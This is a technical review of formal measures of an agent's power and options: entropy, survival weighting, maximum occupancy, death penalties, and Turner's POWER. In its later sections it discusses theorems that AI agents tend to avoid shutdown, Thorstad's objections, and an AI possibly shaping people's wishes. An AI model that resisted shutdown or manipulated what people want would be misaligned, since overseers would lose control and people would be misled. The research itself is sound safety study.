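Without this update, the agent may reverse its own plans. Suppose it can have 1 bit of choice now or 1.5 bits in 100 steps. The delayed offer is worth 0.75 now, so the agent takes the single bit. If both offers are 200 steps further away, they are worth 0.33 and 0.38, and the agent plans to wait for the larger one. At step 200, an agent that starts again with the original weights will take the single bit instead. An agent that has updated its beliefs values the delayed offer at 1.13 and sticks to its plan.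 Fedus and colleagues describe a similar reversal in people, many of whom would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365.

With a known survival probability of 0.99, b bits a step add up to 100b without any other discounting, but with Sozou's weights for an unknown hazard the total is infinite, because 1/(1 + kt) shrinks too slowly for the sum to converge. His distribution allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero, and those cases dominate the average. A designer who uses his weights must therefore also set a finite horizon or keep γ below 1. Fedus and colleagues approximate the weights with standard learning methods by training an agent to estimate values under many discount factors at once and then combining the estimates.

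### The exchange rate between options and risk

Since options and survival enter the same formula, more of one can make up for less of the other. At γ = 0.99, an agent with two safe options at each step has 1 bit of choice and scores 100. An agent with four options has 2 bits, and it also scores 100 if its survival probability is 0.9899. Moving from two options to four therefore offsets a hazard of about 1 percent a step. In general, moving from b₁ bits in complete safety to b₂ bits offsets a hazard of

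$$h = \left(\frac{b_2}{b_1}-1\right)\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

For the move from two options to four, this is 11 percent per step at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 percent per step at γ = 0.999.

Some trade of survival for options must be acceptable, because people take small risks for the sake of freedom whenever they leave the house. But at a hazard of 1 percent a step, the agent has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, which is a lot of risk to accept for two more options. The rate of exchange is also hard to justify because it is a side effect of choosing γ. Designers usually choose γ to make a sum converge or to set the measure's time horizon, without deciding how much risk the agent should accept for more options.

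Enough options can also offset any level of risk. At γ = 0.99, a choice among 1,024 options offsets a hazard of 9 percent a step. Under the first formula, a single choice among 2¹⁰⁰ ways to die scores as much as a choice between two safe options at every step, forever. Counting only the choices that the agent survives removes this last case, but still lets enough options offset very high hazards.

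A designer who finds this too reckless can raise γ, but the measure can then become too cautious. Suppose a perfectly safe cage has two levers, while open country offers 1,024 options with a 1 percent risk of destruction at each step. The open country scores 503 to the cage's 100 at γ = 0.99, but 910 to the cage's 1,000 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the cage's score grows without limit, while the open country's score can never exceed 1,000. If γ is close enough to 1, the measure will therefore rank two safe levers above any given number of options that come with a constant risk.

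Adding up the bits also assumes neutrality toward risk. Without discounting, for example, 50 certain steps with 1 bit each have the same value as a coin flip between immediate death and 100 such steps. Bommier calls this temporal risk neutrality and finds it odd that economists who study mortality rely on it, since few risks have consequences as lasting as death.

Bommier's alternative applies a function φ to the lifetime total before averaging over dates of death. If φ is concave, so that each extra bit adds less than the one before, the 50 certain steps are better than the coin flip, and future options get less weight than under a plain sum. Suppose an agent has 1 bit of choice now and an even chance of living to a second step with 1 more bit. Under a plain sum, a small increase at the second step is worth 50 percent as much as the same increase now. If φ is the square root, it is worth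 only 41 percent as much, because an increase now also raises the total for a short life, where each extra bit adds more.

The drawback for a measure of power is that the score no longer splits into a separate term for each step. The value of an agent's future options then depends on how many options it has already had. But two agents in identical situations should presumably have the same power, even if one had more options in the past.

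### Why destruction must have the lowest score

All the totals so far give a dead agent 0 and a living agent at least 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can happen when a living agent's value falls below zero. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a weighted mixture of all computable models of its environment. For technical reasons, the probabilities these models assign to the agent's possible next perceptions may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3 percent chance of dying, after which it perceives nothing and takes no action.

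For an agent that maximises expected reward, missing probability is provably equivalent to an absorbing dead state with a reward of 0. This reward doesn't have to be specified in the model, because missing futures add nothing to the expected reward.

When death has a value of zero, whether an agent avoids it can depend on the sign of its rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment and always has at least one action with a non-zero value. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

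For example, suppose an agent in Room A gets a reward of 0.5 for every step it survives, with γ = 0.9. Staying alive is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent takes the safe action. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −5, and any of the seven lethal actions is better. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount. Here a policy loses the constant only for the steps the agent survives, so the policies that keep it alive longest lose the most.

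A survival-weighted score must therefore give destruction its lowest possible value. The entropy of a finite list of actions meets this condition because it is never negative, but the entropy of a continuous range of actions can be negative. An agent that picks a steering angle evenly from a range of width w has an entropy of log₂ w bits, which is −3.3 if w is 0.1. On a narrow mountain road, this agent would raise its score from −3.3 to zero by driving off the edge. Subtracting the average score to make learning more stable can cause the same problem.

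Giving death the minimum score still allows ties, since an agent that always takes the safe action in Room A scores 0, the same as a dead one. The designer can break the tie by adding a constant c for every step the agent is alive, which makes the total (b + c)/(1 − γσ). A larger c also reduces the risk that extra options can offset. At γ = 0.99, moving from two options to four offsets a 1 percent risk of death per step when c is 0, but only 0.5 percent when c is 1 and 0.1 percent when c is 9. The designer can choose how much bare survival is worth without changing the measure's time horizon. But a large c makes the cage more attractive, even if it has only one lever position.

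Martin and colleagues similarly describe the range of rewards as a parameter that controls an agent's drive to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest giving an AI system negative rewards as a safeguard, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a major design challenge.

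Estimating σ from an agent's own experience can be misleading. An agent can't observe its own death, so its experience never counts in favour of the more dangerous hypothesis. Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, even if the true chance doesn't.

In the earlier example with k = 0.01, if the true hazard is 1 percent, about 5 percent of agents survive 300 steps, and all of them will by then expect a hazard of 0.25 percent. Their estimates are too low in this world, although they would be right on average across many worlds if the designer's initial beliefs matched the real spread of hazards. It is safer to estimate the hazard from records that include the agents that died.

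This growing confidence applies only to risks the agent has taken. An agent that never steps off a cliff gets no evidence about the fall and may continue to believe it would be fatal.

### Survival as the whole objective

*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) makes the agent's objective the probability of being alive at every step up to a horizon T, and does not count options. This probability is a product of the survival probabilities at each step, but reinforcement learning works with sums of rewards, so Yoshida sets the reward at each step to the logarithm of that step's survival probability. A perfectly safe step has a reward of 0, and a step with a 90 percent chance of survival has a reward of −0.105.

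Yoshida shows that the expected sum of these rewards is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, so the policy with the best bound may not be the one most likely to survive. Suppose one route is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to leave the agent a 1 percent chance of survival, while another always leaves it a 40 percent chance. The first route gives the agent a 50.5 percent chance of survival overall, but because the logarithm of 1 percent is so negative, its expected reward is −2.3, compared with −0.9 for the second. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore picks the second route, even though it is less likely to survive.

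Yoshida tested the reward on a simulated agent in a three-by-three grid with one food object and one poisonous object, which the agent at first couldn't tell apart. It could move in four directions or eat. Its battery lost 1 point at each step and gained 5 from food. The agent was safest at a battery level of 60. Its chance of surviving a step fell to 90 percent at 50 or 70, and to 67 percent at 40 or 80. Poison halved the chance of survival at any battery level.

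The median survival time grew over training, while agents that acted at random survived at most 25 steps. The trained agents kept their batteries near 60, and the median number of poisonous objects they ate was zero. They learned to do this without receiving a positive reward for eating food.

In Yoshida's derivation, rewards that are never positive don't encourage the suicidal behaviour that Martin and colleagues describe. The sum covers all T steps whether or not the agent has died, so dying early does not avoid any negative rewards. But the simulated episodes ended at death. If the future after death counts as 0 and there is no discounting, an agent with a 1 percent chance of dying at each step expects a total of −1.005, and one with a 10 percent chance expects −1.054, so the agent would have almost no reason to prefer a life ten times as long. Yoshida's discount factor of 0.95 probably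 helped, since it changes the totals to −0.17 and −0.73 if the future after death still counts as 0.

Survival probability alone is a poor measure of power because it ignores how many options an agent has. The safest policy survives with certainty in both rooms, so the rooms get the same score. A cell that allowed only one safe action would also get that score.

### Attitudes to risk near the end of a budget

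An agent may become cautious or reckless even if its designer never specified an attitude to risk. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give an agent a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The agent must stop permanently when the budget reaches zero, and it can never lose more than it has. Its task is to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed horizon.

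One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The user leaves when the budget runs out. The table compares three kinds of reply when the budget is 10 and the assistant has one reply left.

| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
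| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one. A loss of 20 ends the conversation just as a loss of 100 does, so only the probability of a loss affects the assistant's choice.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions under which each attitude appears. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to take the safest action, since it would lose all its future rewards if it were ruined. The assistant therefore asks for more detail when satisfaction is low and many replies remain. With a small budget and little time left, the agent favours the action with the best possible gains and ignores how bad the losses could be.

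In another example, an agent chooses between a certain gain of 1 and a fair coin flip for plus or minus 10. The certain gain is safer and better on average. But with one step left and a budget of b, the coin flip is worth 5 − b/2 to the agent, so it gambles whenever b is below 8.

Larger penalties don't correct this behaviour, because the cap makes a loss of 1,000 equivalent to a loss of 10. The penalty method in the previous section worked because the agent bore the full penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead propose raising the reward for an alternative that cannot lead to the unwanted outcome. In the assistant example, the reward for asking for more detail would have to rise from 1 to more than 9. If every available action could lead to the unwanted outcome, they can't guarantee that any change to the rewards will prevent it.

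An agent with a longer horizon also gambles less, because it has more to lose. These results assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so they don't predict how much any real system would gamble.

Measuring options over a finite horizon creates a similar incentive. At the last step, surviving adds no further choices that the measure counts, so an agent that maximises its bits of choice would pick at random among all eight actions in Room A, seven of which would kill it.

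## Using the entropy of future paths

The survival-weighted total b/(1 − γσ) depends on the policy the designer chooses. The designer could instead score each state by the largest total that any policy can achieve from it. The maximum occupancy principle, under which agents maximise path entropy, produces this kind of score.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) presents the principle as a theory of behaviour without rewards. In this theory, an animal eats so that it can keep moving, and survival matters only because a dead animal can no longer act.

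### From unlikely steps to the value of a state

A path is the sequence of actions and states that an agent passes through. Each step earns minus the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely step earns more than a likely one. The return of a whole path τ is

$$R(\tau) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \ln\Big(\pi(a_t|s_t)^{\alpha}\;p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\Big)$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The weight α sets how much the agent's own unpredictability counts, and β does the same for the world's. An action that the agent was certain to take earns ln 1 = 0, and one of eight equally likely actions earns ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

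On average over all paths, the return is a discounted sum of entropies: α times the entropy of each action plus β times the entropy of the state that follows. The value V of a state is the highest such average that any policy can achieve from there. It satisfies a recursive equation:

$$V(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'|s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

Each available action contributes one term to the sum, and the term grows exponentially with the value of the future it leads to. The best policy picks each action with a probability equal to its term's share of the sum. Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and an agent can choose between two doors, one leading to a state worth 10 nats and the other to a state worth 8. The terms are e⁹ and e^7.2, so the agent takes the better door 86 percent of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has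 exactly one solution, and that applying the equation repeatedly from any starting guess leads to it.

### Why entropy and not some other measure

Four conditions justify using a logarithm to measure the gain C(p) from a step. The gain must depend only on the step's probability p, fall as p rises, and vary smoothly with p. It must also be additive, meaning that the expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second. Only the functions C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive, meet all four conditions.

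The proof first shows that C(1) = 0. Two certain steps in a row form a certain path, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1), and C(1) must be 0. If an agent moves on with probability t and then lands in one of n equally likely states, additivity requires C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Differentiating this equation and varying t and n shows that t times the slope of C at t is the same for every t. The only smooth functions with this property and C(1) = 0 are multiples of the logarithm.

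The theorem relies mostly on additivity, which is a natural requirement for something an agent is supposed to accumulate. But none of the conditions concerns destruction. The agent earns as much for a step that kills it as for any other step of the same probability, and loses only what it would have earned afterwards. The theorem also applies to the joint probability of an action and the state that follows it, which weights the two equally, though the paper later allows any weights. In a deterministic world, such as the two rooms, the choice of β makes no difference.

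### Scoring the two rooms

In this model, a dead agent has only one action, staying dead, so its value is zero. That is the lowest possible value when the number of actions is finite and no weight is negative. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues infer that an agent following the principle has a survival instinct, although it receives no reward for surviving.

The inference is right about which states the agent prefers. But the agent may still take a lethal action, because the best policy gives some probability to every available action. An action that leads to certain death still contributes e⁰, or 1, to the sum.

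Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not score rooms like these two, so the figures below are new arithmetic that applies their equation with α = 1 and β = 0. Room A has seven lethal actions and one that leads back to the room, and Room B has three safe actions, which gives

$$V_A=\ln\left(7+e^{\gamma V_A}\right),\qquad V_B=\frac{\ln 3}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor γ | Value of Room A (nats) | Chance of a lethal action per step in Room A | Value of Room B (nats) |
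|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 69% | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 3.23 | 28% | 10.99 |
| 0.99 | 4.97 | 4.9% | 109.9 |
| 0.999 | 6.92 | 0.7% | 1,099 |

At γ = 0.9, Room B scores more than three times as high as Room A, and the number of different deaths in the model has no effect on either score. An agent in a corridor between the rooms would usually choose Room B. Room A scores higher only when γ is below about 0.53, where the agent gives little weight to anything beyond its next two steps.

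An agent confined to Room A, however, survives only 3.6 steps on average at γ = 0.9, because it picks the safe action 72 percent of the time and each lethal action about 4 percent of the time. At γ = 0.999, a planning horizon of about 1,000 steps, it still survives only 145 steps on average, although it could live forever by repeating the safe action. Repeating one action forever has zero entropy, so the agent accepts some risk of death in order to vary its actions.

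Adding a lethal action always raises the value, because it adds 1 to the sum. A room with only one safe action is worth 0, and adding one lethal action raises that to 1.80 nats at γ = 0.9. A room with one safe action and 39,366 lethal ones would have the same value as Room B, and an agent in it would choose a lethal action two times out of three.

The same equation makes an agent very cautious when it has a good future to lose. Adding a trapdoor over a pit to Room B raises the value by only 0.0002 nats, and the agent steps through the trapdoor about once in 59,000 steps. By dying in Room B, the agent would give up three futures worth almost 11 nats each, whereas in Room A it would give up a single future worth about 3 nats, most of which comes from the chance to choose among deaths later.

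The agent's aversion to death also depends on using plain entropy. Many learning algorithms instead use relative entropy, which measures how far a policy departs from a default policy. If the default is to pick uniformly among the available actions, the score at each step is the entropy minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. The maximum score is zero in every state, including death. Both rooms would therefore score 0, and the best policy in Room A would be to act at random. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this version on a grid with food, the agent died very quickly.

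### What occupancy agents do

In their first experiment, the occupancy agent lived on a grid of four connected rooms, each five cells by five, with food in a far corner of every room. It could move in eight directions or stand still. It could store up to 100 units of energy, used one unit per step, and died at zero. The researchers compared it with a survival agent, which received a reward of 1 for each step it was alive, plus a tiny bonus for food to break ties. To give the survival agent some variety, they made it act at random 45 percent of the time. At that rate, it still lived as long as the occupancy agent.

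Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms, while the survival agent spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved purely at random died before visiting much of the grid. The occupancy agent's randomness depended on its energy. When it was close to starving, it went straight to the food, because any other move would have led to its death and left it with no future paths.

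A second grid had a mouse, a cat, one source of food and an obstacle in the middle. The mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter. The occupancy mouse learned to lure the cat around the obstacle and then run to the unguarded food. It circled about equally often in both directions, while a survival mouse with the same average lifespan went clockwise in up to 90 percent of its circuits. When its energy was low, the occupancy mouse risked being caught to avoid starvation.

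The cartpole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. It "dies" if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track. The survival agent held the pole nearly upright to stay as far from danger as it could. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side through a wide range of angles, which the researchers compare to dancing.

The last test used a simulated four-legged robot that dies if its body drops too low or rises too high. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so the researchers trained the robot with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that combines reward with entropy, and set the reward to zero. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin. With a limited energy supply and one food source, it walked straight to the food and then wandered. The robot's actions are continuous, though, so death isn't guaranteed to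 have the lowest value.

Because the researchers matched lifespans, these comparisons measure how varied an agent's behaviour is for a given length of life. They can't show that path entropy protects an agent better than a direct reward for surviving would. The environments also resemble Room B with a trapdoor more than Room A. A healthy agent with nine moves and γ = 0.99 can expect up to 220 nats of future path entropy, so it has almost no incentive to end its life.

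Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested two other objectives that need no task reward. Empowerment agents that looked five steps ahead moved between the middle of a room and the food, and they held the pole upright on the cartpole. The other objective came from active inference, a theory in which an agent prefers certain outcomes in advance and acts to minimise its expected free energy, which measures how far it expects to depart from those preferences. These agents also kept to a small part of the grid. The researchers prove that in a deterministic world, over an unlimited horizon, an active-inference agent that prefers all living states equally behaves just like the survival agent.

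### When randomness in the world counts

All the agents so far had β = 0. A positive β also rewards the agent for being in places where it can't predict what will happen. To test this, the researchers made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time there. Agents with more foresight spent less time there, since they couldn't count on reaching food from the noisy room.

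The danger is clearer on the cartpole. In the right half of the track, the force the agent chose sometimes failed to act. Agents with β = 0 spent less time there as failures became more common, but agents with a positive β moved towards it. For some settings, this significantly reduced how long they survived. The four-legged robot also tended to move towards noisy ground, but this had little effect on its survival time.

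State entropy can reward uncertainty about survival. With β = 1, an action that kills the agent half the time has two possible outcomes, so it earns a bonus of 0.69 nats. Certain death and a perfectly safe move both earn no bonus.

In one experiment, the same term produced behaviour that the paper calls a basic form of altruism. An agent shared a grid with a randomly moving pet and could open or close a fence that confined the pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1, when the agent gave up the chance to play with the lever to leave it open. But in the formula, the pet's freedom is only a source of randomness in the next state, so a noisy machine would have had the same effect.

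Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β would approximate empowerment, since it favours predictable results, but it would also remove the guarantee about death. Suppose every action in Room B threw the agent at random into one of four positions. With β = −1, each step would add ln 3 − ln 4, or −0.29 nats. At γ = 0.9 the room's value would be −2.9, so the agent would score higher by dying. Empowerment itself would only fall to zero in such a room, because mutual information can't be negative.

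### Adding a penalty for death

Room A's score is too high because each lethal action adds 1 to the sum. If the agent pays a penalty P when it takes a lethal action, each one adds only e^−P:

$$V_A=\ln\left(7e^{-P}+e^{\gamma V_A}\right)$$

At γ = 0.9, a penalty of P = 2 nats lowers Room A's value from 3.23 to 1.77 and the agent's chance of choosing death from 28 to 16 percent per step. At P = 5, the value is 0.34 and the chance is 3.4 percent. At P = 10, they are 0.003 and 0.03 percent. As P grows, Room A's value approaches 0, the value of a room whose only action is safe. Room B's value is 10.99 for every P.

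The combination also ranks the states from which an agent can survive, which a penalty alone did not do for the rowing boat above the waterfall. The table gives the path entropy of the boat's states at γ = 0.9.

| State | No penalty | Limit of a very large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| Calm water | 4.74 | 4.49 |
| Current | 2.47 | 0 |
| Rapids | 1.05 | falls without limit |
| Brink | 0.69 | falls without limit |

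Without a penalty, even a doomed crew has a positive score, and a crew in the current drifts towards the rapids 22 percent of the time. With a very large penalty, only viable actions count, and the harbour scores much higher than the current.

Massiani and colleagues study this combination in *Viability of Future Actions*, for agents that also have a task. Their objective is the task reward, plus the temperature α times the path entropy, minus P times a discounted count of failures. They prove in their first theorem that as the temperature rises, the best safe policy approaches the safe policy with the greatest path entropy, and its own path entropy never falls. The temperature therefore controls how much the agent values keeping viable actions available.

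The second theorem shows that, for any small probability δ, the best policy above some finite penalty gives each unviable action a probability of at most δ while the agent is still in the viability kernel. Entropy keeps every action's probability above zero however large the penalty, so the policy is never perfectly safe. But above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every viable state is safe. A designer can therefore train a stochastic policy and then deploy an agent that always takes that policy's most likely action.

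That last step, always taking the most likely action, keeps the agent alive in Room A even without a penalty, because the safe action is far more likely than any single lethal one. But the agent then has no variety of action, and its behavior differs from that of the random policy that scored 3.23 nats, which nobody deploys.

Massiani and colleagues use entropy instead of a plain count of viable actions for a related reason. If an agent earned the logarithm of the number of viable actions in each state it visited, it could collect that reward in a state where most of those actions lead to states with few options, as long as it took the one that didn't. In their example, two routes tie on such a count because one of them gets credit for an extra action that leads to a worse state. Path entropy credits an agent only for actions that its policy uses, so the agent must sometimes end up in the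 states those actions lead to.

One test used a pendulum that starts upright and earns reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, which is further than its motor can hold. Leaning past 90 degrees counts as failure. The researchers trained 25 policies at each temperature without disturbances, then added random torque to each policy's most likely action. With disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum, the pendulum avoided failure in 16 percent of trials at a temperature of 0.1 and in every trial at 0.9. The policies trained at 0.9 avoided failure by leaning less, which earned them less reward.

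The success rate of a simulated one-legged hopping robot also rose, from 31 to 95 percent, under disturbances of up to half its maximum force. At a temperature of 1.0 it fell back to 83 percent, and 11 percent of trials failed without any disturbance. At high temperatures, some of the hoppers had learned to stand still. Massiani and colleagues have no proof that high path entropy protects against disturbances of this kind, so the evidence consists of these tests and a small grid example with a cliff.

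The right penalty also depends on the temperature, because the agent responds to the ratio P/α. On the cliff grid, every fixed penalty stopped working once the temperature was high enough. Enough lethal actions can also cancel out any fixed penalty. With P = 10 and α = 1, about 154,000 lethal actions would restore Room A's original score.

A large penalty causes a different problem when some of the risk is unavoidable. The theorems don't address this case because they assume a deterministic system. Suppose again that a falling rock kills the agent in Room B with probability 0.1 at each step. At γ = 0.9, the room is worth 5.78 nats without a penalty, 0.52 with a penalty of 10, and less than zero with a penalty of 11. It then ranks below a rock-free Room A, where the agent has one safe action and seven ways to die. The penalty that removes the credit for optional deaths also penalizes the agent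 for deaths it can't prevent, so the designer has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for three free choices.

### The cost assigned to dying

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food comes and goes at random, and the agent can see whether a source is full only when standing on it. Elsewhere it keeps a belief, the probability that each source has food. The value equation stays the same, with the belief included in the state, and the value is 0 whenever energy reaches zero.

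They compared this agent with an active-inference agent whose expected free energy combined the risk of ending up in states it did not prefer with the ambiguity of its observations. The inverse temperature, d, controlled how strictly the active-inference agent followed its best option. At d = 10, it lived for 4,883 steps on average and spent 99.8 percent of its time on a single food source. At d = 0.5, it explored most of the grid and lived for 539 steps. At d = 0.8, its lifespan was close to the occupancy agent's, but it travelled between the two food sources only 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent.

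These results depend on the free energy that the designer assigns to being dead. The agent tries to keep free energy low, so this value acts as a penalty for dying. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 0, agents with d below about 2.5 rated a nearly starved state as better than a full one, and so had an incentive to starve. This is probably because a living agent keeps adding free energy whenever its observations are ambiguous, and death ends this, just as it ends the losses of an agent with only negative rewards.

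The agent's preferences imply a particular penalty for dying. The model gave the dead state a preference of one in a million, which means a penalty of −ln(10⁻⁶), or 13.8, at every step. The penalty continues forever after death, so with γ = 0.99 it totals 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382. With a penalty that large, the agent lived much longer but became almost completely predictable. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a total penalty of 100 for their comparison because it produced an agent that both survived and explored. By their formula, 100 corresponds to a preference of 0.37 for being dead, where 1 would mean that death is as good as any other state. The choice of penalty matters little when d is large, but it affects the more exploratory agents, which are the ones most similar to the occupancy agent.

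Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that the occupancy agent needed no such tuning. But it has no particular reason to reduce its uncertainty. In a five-state example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), agents that maximise occupancy check the one unknown fact about their world with a probability of only one third. An agent that doesn't know which of its actions are lethal may therefore make little effort to find out.

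The occupancy agent scores zero at death only if the modeller removes the dead agent's actions. Massiani and colleagues kept those actions in their cliff grid, where a fallen agent can still choose among four directions but stays where it is. With their discount factor of 0.95, it then collects 27.7 nats. If the dead agent in Room A kept its eight actions, it would score 20.8 nats at γ = 0.9, almost twice as much as a living agent in Room B.

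## Counting the goals an agent can reach

Empowerment and path entropy both reward variety, whether or not anyone could want the outcomes. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short note written for a research challenge, objects that a million new ways to make oneself suffer would add nothing to a person's power, because the person doesn't intend to use them. The same is true of the astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. On this view, the wider fault is that both measures count options that serve no purpose the agent might have, and lethal actions are one example.

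The note also objects to counting outcomes that an agent can reach only in principle. Some sequence of turns solves any scrambled Rubik's cube, but most people can't find it. Someone who could nudge three stars orbiting each other could bring about many different futures, but the system is chaotic, so they couldn't aim for any particular one. Power should depend on whether an agent would reach an outcome if it tried.

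The proposed measure starts from a list of utility functions that a person might turn out to have, with a probability for each. For each one, the designer computes how well the person would do if they tried to maximise it, and averages the results. This differs from maximising the average utility function, because the person is expected to learn what they want before they have to act. Keeping options open is therefore valuable only if the person would use them under some plausible utility function.

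The note illustrates this with a puzzle in which a player can push boxes but not pull them. A helper can push a box into a large room, where a person could later place it in eight spots, or into a corridor with only two or three. The person wants the box on one of two targets, both in the corridor. A helper that counts reachable positions chooses the large room, and the person can then never get the box to a target.

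If no plausible utility function favours being dead, Room A's seven lethal actions add nothing to its score. The score therefore depends on which utility functions count as plausible, which the note leaves open. The note also warns that an AI system might influence what people want so that their wishes become easier to satisfy.

### POWER and the reward for being dead

Turner and colleagues take a similar average over reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A reward function R gives every state a number, and V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, states their measure, POWER, as

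$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the score from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose among n final outcomes picks the one with the highest reward. The highest of n such rewards is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n + 1). In the two rooms, this calculation gives the full POWER at every discount factor, because the agent can reach its favourite state in one step and stay there.

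Room A therefore scores 2/3 with one kind of death and 8/9 with seven, while Room B scores 3/4. As with empowerment, the rooms tie at two kinds of death, and Room A scores higher with three or more. Adding a trapdoor over a pit to Room B raises its score to 4/5. Empowerment gives a dead agent zero, but POWER gives it 1/2, because it still has one possible outcome and the average includes reward functions that assign high reward to being dead.

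With seven kinds of death, seven out of eight reward functions make some death the best outcome in Room A. An agent scores as powerful there largely because it could satisfy a preference for any of those deaths.

### Why most reward functions favour survival

This seems to contradict the best-known result about POWER, that most reward functions lead an agent to avoid shutdown. That result depends on representing shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself.

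Suppose an agent can either shut down or move to any of the three positions in Room B. If we shuffle the rewards among these four states in every possible way, the highest reward goes to the shutdown state in a quarter of cases and to a position in Room B in the rest. So most of the shuffled reward functions favour survival, whatever the original rewards were.

The general theorem compares what an agent can do from two states. Each policy produces a visit distribution, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. If the visit distributions available from one state include a relabelled copy of all those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most shuffles. A second theorem compares moves into two regions. Under most shuffles, moving into the region with more options is at least as likely to be optimal as moving into the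 other, as long as the agent can't reach either region another way.

With one or two kinds of death, Room B contains a relabelled copy of everything an agent can do in Room A, so the first theorem ranks Room B at least as high. With three or more, neither room contains a copy of the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Thorstad uses this dependence on the number of shutdown states to criticise the argument that AI systems will seek power. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

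A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and would value them as it values shutdown. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and this also undermines the original argument that agents will avoid shutdown.

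Thorstad makes two further objections. First, the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and they don't by themselves show that an agent would disempower humanity to keep its options open. A world with fewer people to interact with might offer fewer options. Second, an agent acts on the rewards it has, so one that values shutdown most will shut itself down, whatever other agents with shuffled rewards would do. A defender could reply that such an agent was lucky to get those rewards and that slightly different training might have given it others, which is a claim about training that the theorems don't prove.

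The last two objections concern predictions about AI systems, so they matter less when POWER is used to measure what an agent could achieve. Dreamland is more serious for that purpose, because Room A with seven kinds of death has the same flaw.

A simple fix is to set the reward of every destroyed state to 0 in every reward function. Room A then scores 1/2 no matter how many destroyed states can be reached from it, Room B scores 3/4 with or without the trapdoor, and a dead agent scores 0. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, because shuffling the rewards would move the zeros to living states. But the theorem isn't needed to explain why agents avoid death when every reward function assigns living states more reward than destroyed ones.

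The repaired score also falls gradually as risk increases. If a falling rock kills the agent in Room B with probability 0.1 at each step, Room B scores 0.36 at γ = 0.9, which is lower than the score of the rock-free Room A. Room B scores higher than Room A when γ is below about 0.78.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham count goals instead of averaging rewards. They developed individual power for the people who interact with an AI system, first in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and then, with a fuller set of axioms, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). A goal g is a set of states, and a person attains it by entering any of them. The person's capability for the goal is

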